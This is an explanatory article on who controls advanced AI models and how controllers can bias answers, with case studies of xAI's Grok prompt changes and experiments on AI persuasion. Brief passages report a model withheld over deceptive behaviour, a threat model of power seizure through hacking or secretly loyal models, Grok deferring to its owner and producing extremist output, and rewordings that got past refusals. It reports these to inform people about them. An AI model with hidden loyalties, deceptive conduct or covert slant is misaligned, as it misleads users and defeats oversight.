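# Centralised and decentralised control of advanced AI

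## What does it mean to control an AI model, and who controls the leading ones?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large set of numbers and software that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Controlling a model means deciding what it does or who may use it. Several parties usually have some control. One company trains the model, another often owns the computers it runs on, a factory in Taiwan makes the chips inside them, and governments have legal authority over all of these firms. A control point is any place where someone can make such a decision. Control at that point is centralised if one organisation, or a few people in it, can decide alone, and decentralised if no single party can or if many parties each hold their own copy of the model.

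A handful of companies make the most capable current models, which the industry calls frontier models, and a very large number of people use them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by 28 October, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). One person can be counted in both totals, so they do not add up to 2.2 billion people.

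### One question, followed back to its sources

When someone asks ChatGPT whether a wealth tax would work, the question goes to a service that OpenAI runs. Software there checks the account and may screen the words for forbidden subjects before the model produces anything. Whoever runs this access point can turn away one person, a whole country or everybody. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour. Businesses that build products on a model reach it with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. The key only lets its holder send questions to the model, and the developer can cancel it at any time.

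Next the service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. The operator may be the developer or another organisation, such as a bank that has built an assistant on someone else's model. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out topics or prescribe a position on wealth taxes. Changing it takes minutes, doesn't require training the model, and affects every conversation that starts afterwards. The change is also easy to undo because the underlying model stays the same.

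The service then passes the whole text to the model. Computers convert the text into numbers and combine these with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Any leaning in the answer about wealth taxes comes from all the weights together, so nobody can find it by reading through the weights.

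Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Copying the weights is easier than running them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that the largest models whose size developers still report have had around a trillion parameters (roughly, weights) for three years. Stored at one byte each, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading a terabyte of weights takes thirteen of them.

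Developers therefore guard the weights more closely. They can encrypt the file, so that a server needs a decryption key to load it, and limit which staff accounts can read the storage or request that key. Someone who obtains both the file and the key can take a copy of the model, and the company cannot get that copy back. Who holds the keys matters more because the machines often belong to another company. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains that the large cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Whether a cloud company's engineers could read the weights on its machines depends on who holds the decryption keys and whether the chips keep their memory encrypted while they work.

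Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first and longer stage, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, including its manner, refusals and opinions. Developers typically train the model on sample answers, have people or other models rate further answers, and adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. If a team rewarded scepticism about wealth taxes at this stage, every copy of the model would have that scepticism, and changing the system prompt would not reliably remove it.

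A model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave, gives raters a standard to apply. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. The people who write the specification can influence every answer without doing any technical work, but only to the extent that the training team follows the text and the training works. Publishing the specification lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with the developer's stated intentions.

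Training data is harder to inspect. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training code for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The developer chooses which books, websites and records to include and how much weight to give each kind. A model trained on little writing in favour of wealth taxes will tend to argue for them badly. Website owners also have some say, because they can block the software that collects text or charge for access.

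AI models depend on chips and data centres. The owner of a data centre can stop a model by cutting the power or ending a lease, but owning the building does not let it change how the model answers questions. A chip designer has even less direct control. It can refuse new orders, but it usually has no say over chips already in use.

Governments can use the law to intervene at every one of these points. They can forbid a company to export chips, order it to withhold a model, demand records or ask a court to shut down a service. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia left data-centre chip sales in China out of its latest revenue forecast, and American export restrictions remain a serious factor there. Inside a company, voting rights and the board determine who gives the instructions.

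The holders of these points differ a good deal in what they can do to a model.

| Control point | Usual holder | Copy the model? | Alter it? | Withhold it or switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the service | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | No | No | Yes, for one user or for all |
| System prompt | Operator of the product | No | Its behaviour only, and reversibly | Topic by topic |
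| Weights | Developer; anyone, after publication | Yes | Yes, by further training | Only the holder's own copies |
| Post-training | Developer's training staff | Yes, if their credentials cover the weights | Yes, in every later copy | By training in refusals |
| Model specification | Developer's leadership | No | Indirectly, through post-training | By ruling out uses |
| Training data | Developer; owners of the text | No | Before or during training | Owners can withhold text, not the model |
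| Chips and data centres | Cloud companies and chip firms | Only with the keys | Only with the keys | Yes, on their own machines |
| Legal power | Governments and courts | By order | By order | By order, within their jurisdiction |

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, describes three ways one actor could instantly gain exclusive control of advanced AI: hacking the systems, giving them specific loyalties, or seizing them through policy, force or coercion. A hacker needs access to the weights. Someone who wants a loyal model needs to influence its training, and a government that seizes control may need neither if the staff obey its orders. This is a reason to treat these forms of control separately, since a defence against one does little against the others.

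### Open at one point and closed at another

The words "centralised" and "decentralised" only have a clear meaning for one control point at a time, though people often apply them to a whole AI system. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone with the hardware can run R1, retrain it or remove its refusals, and DeepSeek cannot take the copies back, so control of the weights is decentralised. DeepSeek still has centralised control of the training data, which it alone chose and did not publish, and of its own app, where it alone decides who gets an answer. DeepSeek also depended on Nvidia for chips. It trained R1 on the H800, which, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia designed around American export controls.

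Only 4 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 were fully open source, and 80 were released without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. Many developers who release open weights publish them on one central platform, Hugging Face. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The purchase would give Nvidia some control over where people find open models, but not over the copies they have already downloaded.

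Some projects try to decentralise more than the weights, and many borrow from blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, each with its own copy, under rules meant to stop any one of them from rewriting it alone. A token is a tradable unit on that record, used for payment, rewards or votes. (It is unrelated to the text fragments, also called "tokens", that AI models process.) A validator is a participant who checks or scores the work of others. Validators commonly lock up some of their own tokens as a stake. The stake gives them influence over decisions, and some networks can confiscate part of it if a validator breaks the rules.

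### How few hands hold the leading models

Concentration is greatest in chip manufacturing. Stanford HAI found that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The more familiar figure for TSMC's market share, 72.5%, understates its position in AI because it covers all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) took that figure from the research firm TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) used the same data to report that the nearest competitors, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4%.

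Chip design is a little less concentrated. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon providing much of the rest and Huawei a small but growing share. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's market share at 83% in early 2026, but that is a share of the value of chips sold in one quarter, whereas Stanford HAI's figure is a share of the computing power of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the three months to 25 October 2026.

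Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at more than two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 71% for all five. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a falling share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and Chinese firms can also rent computers abroad, so they may use more computing power than the estimate suggests.

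Much of this capacity is for rent. Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, so the shares are a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter.

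The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100. The middle estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order of the top two is uncertain, because the plausible range for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. These estimates add up to 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports for the whole world. Epoch AI had likewise judged that the top developers probably use less than half of the total. The number of chips in existence therefore does not explain why so few developers are at the frontier, though a newcomer would still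 have to persuade the owners to part with them.

OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies machines to a company that competes directly with its own Gemini models. SpaceX, whose AI division also builds frontier models, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A company that supplies a rival's computing could in principle switch off the rival's model, but contracts and the loss of rental income deter it. A developer that rents from several suppliers can also move at least part of its work if one cuts it off.

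No comparable market share figure exists for training data or skilled staff. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that a small number of corporations and countries hold most of the data, talent and computing infrastructure that frontier AI requires. This statement summarises discussions and is not a measurement.

Companies, not universities or governments, produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI attributes 59 of the year's notable models to the United States and 35 to China. The gap in income is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

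TSMC comes closest to being able to decide alone for the whole industry, but it could decide only whether new chips get made, not what a model answers. Developers control the answers, and each sets the training, specification and access rules for its own models. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's choices about the wealth-tax question can ask Google's or Anthropic's models instead, or run an open model, but has no say in how any of these companies trains its next model.

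## How can whoever controls a model bias its answers?

A developer that wanted its model to argue against a wealth tax could change the training data, the rewards in post-training, the model specification, the system prompt, the sources the model searches, or the filters that decide which questions get an answer. Any of these can also bias answers unintentionally. A model is biased, in the sense used here, if what it says or leaves out consistently favours one side where informed people disagree, or leads readers away from the evidence where the evidence settles the matter.

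The six methods differ most in how quickly they take effect and how much of the change outsiders can see. The times and staff numbers below are rough estimates because developers rarely describe their procedures.

| Means | Time until answers change | People needed | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, with the next model | A data team, though one person may set a filtering rule | Almost nothing |
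| Rewards and raters | Days to weeks | A small training team, plus raters who may not know the aim | Only the changed answers |
| Model specification | Until the next round of post-training | A few authors and a team that follows them | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | Minutes | One employee with access | The text, if the developer publishes all of it |
| Search sources | Minutes to days | A few engineers | The links cited, but not the pages passed over |
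| Filters and refusals | Minutes for a separate filter, longer for trained refusals | A few engineers | The refusal, but seldom the rule behind it |

### Training data, rewards and the specification

Deleting a few articles in favour of a wealth tax from the training data would have little effect, because the same arguments would remain in thousands of other texts. To bias the model noticeably, a developer has to make choices about whole categories of text, such as leaving out a type of website or repeating favoured texts many times, and then train a new model on the changed mixture. Training data is therefore a slow and expensive tool for promoting a single opinion, and most of the bias it causes probably arises unintentionally.

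Even routinely cleaning the data requires judgement. Language models from before November 2022 often produced antisemitic and Islamophobic text, according to a researcher in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and OpenAI has since employed large numbers of often low-paid workers to remove toxic material. If they were told to treat harsh criticism of a religion as hate speech, the model's data would exclude some arguments along with the abuse.

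Post-training is faster and more precise, because a team can reward exactly the lean it wants. The raters need not know the aim, since each of them sees only a few answers and a guide to choosing between them. They can also bring in a lean of their own. If most raters find one side's arguments more reasonable, the model learns to produce those arguments although nobody asked for them. (The same technique could in principle build in a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group.)

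A specification can set a model's editorial line in one sentence, but the people who apply it must decide much of what that sentence means. In its Model Spec, OpenAI requires ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view", as a company spokesperson pointed out in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Two people rating the model's answers could both accept that rule and still disagree about whether an answer on wealth taxes should begin with inequality or with capital leaving the country. Outsiders can't tell from a published specification what guidance the raters received.

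### How xAI changed Grok's system prompt

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so users quickly notice when its answers change. In February 2025 they discovered that an update to its system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who it said had not yet absorbed the company's culture.

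Removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers. In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might also be retraining the model or adjusting the probabilities of its outputs. This is an inference, and an ordinary model update could have had the same effect. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such methods.

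In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies, according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person responsible had bypassed the existing review process. xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter review and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

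A day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder wrote that the model had probably applied it to a subject its author had not intended it to cover. xAI did not confirm the link. If this explanation is right, an operator who uses a prompt to bias one answer can't be sure which other answers it will change.

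The worst episode came in July, after xAI had begun publishing prompts. PolitiFact recounts that over the weekend of 4 July, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users soon noticed right-leaning answers. Fortune (2025) reported one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

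xAI apologised and traced the cause to a change in the software that feeds the bot, separate from the language model itself. The change had been active for 16 hours, according to the apology in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains. To find the exact cause, xAI ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and watching what changes. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the lines it blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply to a post "just like a human". These are not the lines that PolitiFact quotes from the published prompt. Publication helps outsiders only if it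 covers everything the model receives.

The New York Times measured how far system prompts had moved Grok's politics. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the connection software developers use. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over the preceding months. Only the prompt changed between runs, so the differences can be attributed to it. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

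The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. So most of the public Grok's rightward lean at the time seems to have come from a few lines of instructions, not from training. The test was small, but comparing two versions of Grok avoids much of the argument about where the political centre lies.

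Some of the changed answers were about facts. In June 2025 Grok answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. On another occasion, when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning". The answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes.

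### The sources a model searches

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the pages they find shape the answer. An operator can block a site, rank some outlets higher or tell the model what kind of source to trust. These changes take effect immediately, and the user sees only the links included in the answer.

Sometimes a model defers to its owner without any employee telling it to, as Grok 4, released in July 2025, did by xAI's account. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often looked up Musk's first. According to xAI's statement, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI decided that this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI and added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok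 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, required a single name, and compared the models' searches. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, OpenAI's model relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, the last three of which have content partnerships with OpenAI. OpenAI's model searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for positions on immigration,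 taxes and crime. OpenAI's model sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican.

Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, chose a Republican in one and declined to answer in five. Grok made no choice in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh suggested that the lean of OpenAI's model lies in its weights, whereas Grok's depends largely on what it searches for and finds. However, UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra text fragments that the researchers could neither read nor remove. If these were instructions, they may have steered the searches.

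Gaps in the public record can also bias an answer. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who used ChatGPT to compare two Senate candidates. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but had found less detailed material about her challenger. Newcomers often lack the voting records that incumbents have, so a model that faithfully reports what it finds will tend to provide more information about incumbents.

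### Filters, refusals and China's content rules

A developer can keep a subject out of a model's answers by training the model to refuse, or by running separate software that blocks the question or deletes the reply. China's government requires this kind of control by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer, which include questions about China's political system. A developer therefore can't comply by refusing every political question. The model has to give acceptable answers to some of them, so the rules can produce slanted answers as well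 as refusals.

These rules apply to every company that offers such a service in China, so a user who dislikes one Chinese chatbot's answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre will not get a more candid one from a competitor.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) looked for this bias by comparing how often models refused questions about political figures from many countries. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when the question was in Russian. Domestic censorship does not explain all the results, however, since the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some apparent refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person.

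Safety training also causes refusals, and researchers have to distinguish these from censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a question and asking again. If the original question was harmless and the model now refuses less often, the political content probably triggered the refusals. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refuses a question that is sensitive in China but answers one that is sensitive in France.

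*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, called difference-in-differences. It tests four Chinese and four American models on 116 harmful requests, some political and the others equally severe but not political. As an invented example, suppose the Chinese models refused 70% of the political requests and 50% of the others, while the American models refused 55% and 50%. The gaps would be 20 and 5 points, and the 15-point difference between them would be the effect specific to politics in Chinese models. Being more cautious about everything would not produce this difference. With only eight models, chance remains a concern. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight as Chinese, so even the most extreme possible result would occur in one of 70 random labellings, or 1.4% of the time.

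Refusal rates don't count answers that are given but slanted. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre chose which narratives to test and is part of a government that competes with China in AI, so a replication by a group outside that government would be stronger evidence.

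### Intent, disclosure and the meaning of "neutral"

The Grok prompts of February and May 2025 were deliberate bias, because somebody wrote an instruction to produce a particular political answer and did not tell users. xAI's management says it did not approve the prompts, which affects who is to blame, but users received the biased answers either way. Grok's praise of Hitler in July is harder to classify, because xAI had chosen to make Grok more provocative but evidently did not want that result.

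In early 2024, Google's Gemini model drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. The errors were unintended. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

A company can also announce its editorial line, as a magazine of opinion does. By March 2026 xAI was advertising Grok 4.20 as the "only non-woke AI in existence". Musk praised it for answering a plain "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude had answered yes, and Gemini had called the matter complex. The advertising gave users fair warning of Grok 4.20's politics, but xAI presented those politics as "maximum truth" rather than a point of view, and a user who believes that has learned little about the model's political lean.

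Their dispute is partly about what neutrality means. It could mean giving each side equal space, staying near the middle of public opinion, following the evidence, or declining to answer. These conflict in practice. On political violence, the research favours one side's account, so an answer that gives both sides equal space will misstate it. The middle of public opinion on a wealth tax differs between France and Texas. The Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall explains in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) that evidence alone can't settle most such questions, because people have to add their values to the facts.

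### The American order on neutral models

The US government has nevertheless tried to require neutrality in the models it buys. *Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is that a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is that it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs. The only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars study both, so a model that accurately summarised their research could satisfy the first principle and still be accused of violating the second.

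The order exempts judgements that the user asks for or can readily find out about. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specification or evaluations. In effect, the order lets developers give a model an editorial line as long as they declare it.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Every vendor must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. None of these would have revealed the instruction that somebody slipped into Grok's prompt in May 2025. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of filters, results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, but they don't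 have to. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the White House guidance does not ban any particular model and mainly requires disclosure. Lawfare criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient about existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) relayed the requirements in an acquisition letter.

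The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft called for vendors to make commercial efforts to comply, and the June draft required them to comply, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. After objections from industry and civil liberties groups, the final clause, in force since 19 October, calls only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements. But FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

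Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, saw the retreat as a sign that the original requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that "ideological content" means different things to different people. GSA replied that it had listened to such comments and clarified its definitions. The new wording is easier for a vendor to meet, but the contract doesn't define ideology, so officials can apply their own definition.

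### How researchers test for political slant

To test a model for political bias, a researcher can give it a political questionnaire, have people rate its open-ended answers, or send it pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as a speech for a wealth tax and one against it. Each method needs a rule for turning answers into a score, and the choice of rule can determine which models look biased.

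A Washington Post test in June 2026 classed 80% of ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning and 3% as right-leaning. It classed 43% of Claude's answers and 7% of Gemini's as left-leaning, and the rest of both models' answers as balanced. Grok's answers were 40% left-leaning and 33% right-leaning, according to The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Subtracting the right-leaning share from the left-leaning share gives Grok and Gemini the same net score, 7 points to the left, even though 93% of Gemini's answers were balanced and at most 27% of Grok's were. The net score therefore doesn't show that a user who asks one question is likely to get a slanted answer from Grok and a balanced one from Gemini.

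OpenAI, by contrast, told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any detectable political bias. Both figures could be correct, because real use includes recipes, homework and computer code, where politics hardly arises, whereas the Post asked about politics every time. OpenAI also chose its own definition of bias and ran its own test. Its figure measures how often responses of all kinds are slanted, so it is of little help to someone asking about a political topic such as wealth taxes.

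Questionnaires that force a choice can also mislead because they hide how strong a preference is. If a model's calculations favour the Democrat by 51% to 49% in every race, and the software always picks the likelier name, the model will choose the Democrat every time, just as it would if the odds were 99 to 1. Convovo's figure of 97% therefore shows that OpenAI's model leans consistently, but not that it leans strongly. Small changes in wording or in the order of the options can also flip a close choice, so a careful test repeats each question in several forms.

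OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the model through a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, while the ChatGPT app declined to give one. Parikh replied that simple rewordings got around the apps' refusal and produced largely the same choices, and that the same preferences could appear when people ask which issues matter most. IBTimes UK does not report a test of such ordinary conversations. Without one, the 97% is evidence of a preference in the model but does not show how often ChatGPT's users encounter it.

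## How far can a biased model change what people believe and do?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a model that argued for a policy moved people's agreement with that policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift disappeared within months. Preferences between American presidential candidates moved less, by about 1.5 to 4 points.

Those figures come from models that researchers instructed to persuade. A developer that wanted to bias its model quietly would more likely slant ordinary help, such as a summary a user asks for about a wealth tax. Researchers have tested slanted help too, but with fewer people and mostly older models, and the main studies measured opinions only right after the task.

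### Slanted help with ordinary tasks

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a biased writing assistant can change people's opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest used an editor in which OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested how to continue their sentences. A hidden instruction made GPT-3 favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which social scientists usually call small.

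Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who agreed with it found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Laziness explains only part of the result, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help from the model. The assistant's influence was present from the first sentence and did not grow as people read more suggestions, so persuasion by good arguments is probably not the whole explanation either. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to another mechanism. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. Someone who would otherwise have thought of an objection to a wealth tax may not do so while considering three suggested arguments in favour.

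*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 2,582 people and more serious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants did not notice its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even for people who did not accept the suggested text.

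A chatbot that answers questions is closer to how most people use AI. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning bias. Participants used it for two tasks, in random order. In one, they learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and most treated the model like a search engine. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds between four services, and asked the model for feedback on their first attempt.

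On average, Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and raised the share for veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6% from public safety and spent most of it on education and welfare. The three versions used much the same rhetorical techniques but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Answers can be slanted in this way without stating anything false, so fact-checking would not expose them.

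About 54% of the people with a biased model recognised the bias, and their choices shifted about as much as everyone else's. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and with so few participants they could have missed a moderate difference. Even the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on subjects that liberals tend to support.

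Biased search results can have a similar effect without any text from a model. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the number of participants who chose the side the results favoured rose from 135 to 159 after they searched. This matters for chatbots because an operator can restrict the sources a model searches.

All these researchers deliberately gave their models a strong slant. Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the assistant's complete sentences, and 86% of those sentences supported the intended side. A commercial model with a mild slant would probably move people less per conversation.

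### Models that argue a case

The experiments with openly persuasive models are much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Compared with people who had no such conversation, their agreement moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move agreement by 15.9 points overall.

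Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Information about the individual user added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear gain from tailoring messages, and none from interaction. In the much larger British study, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

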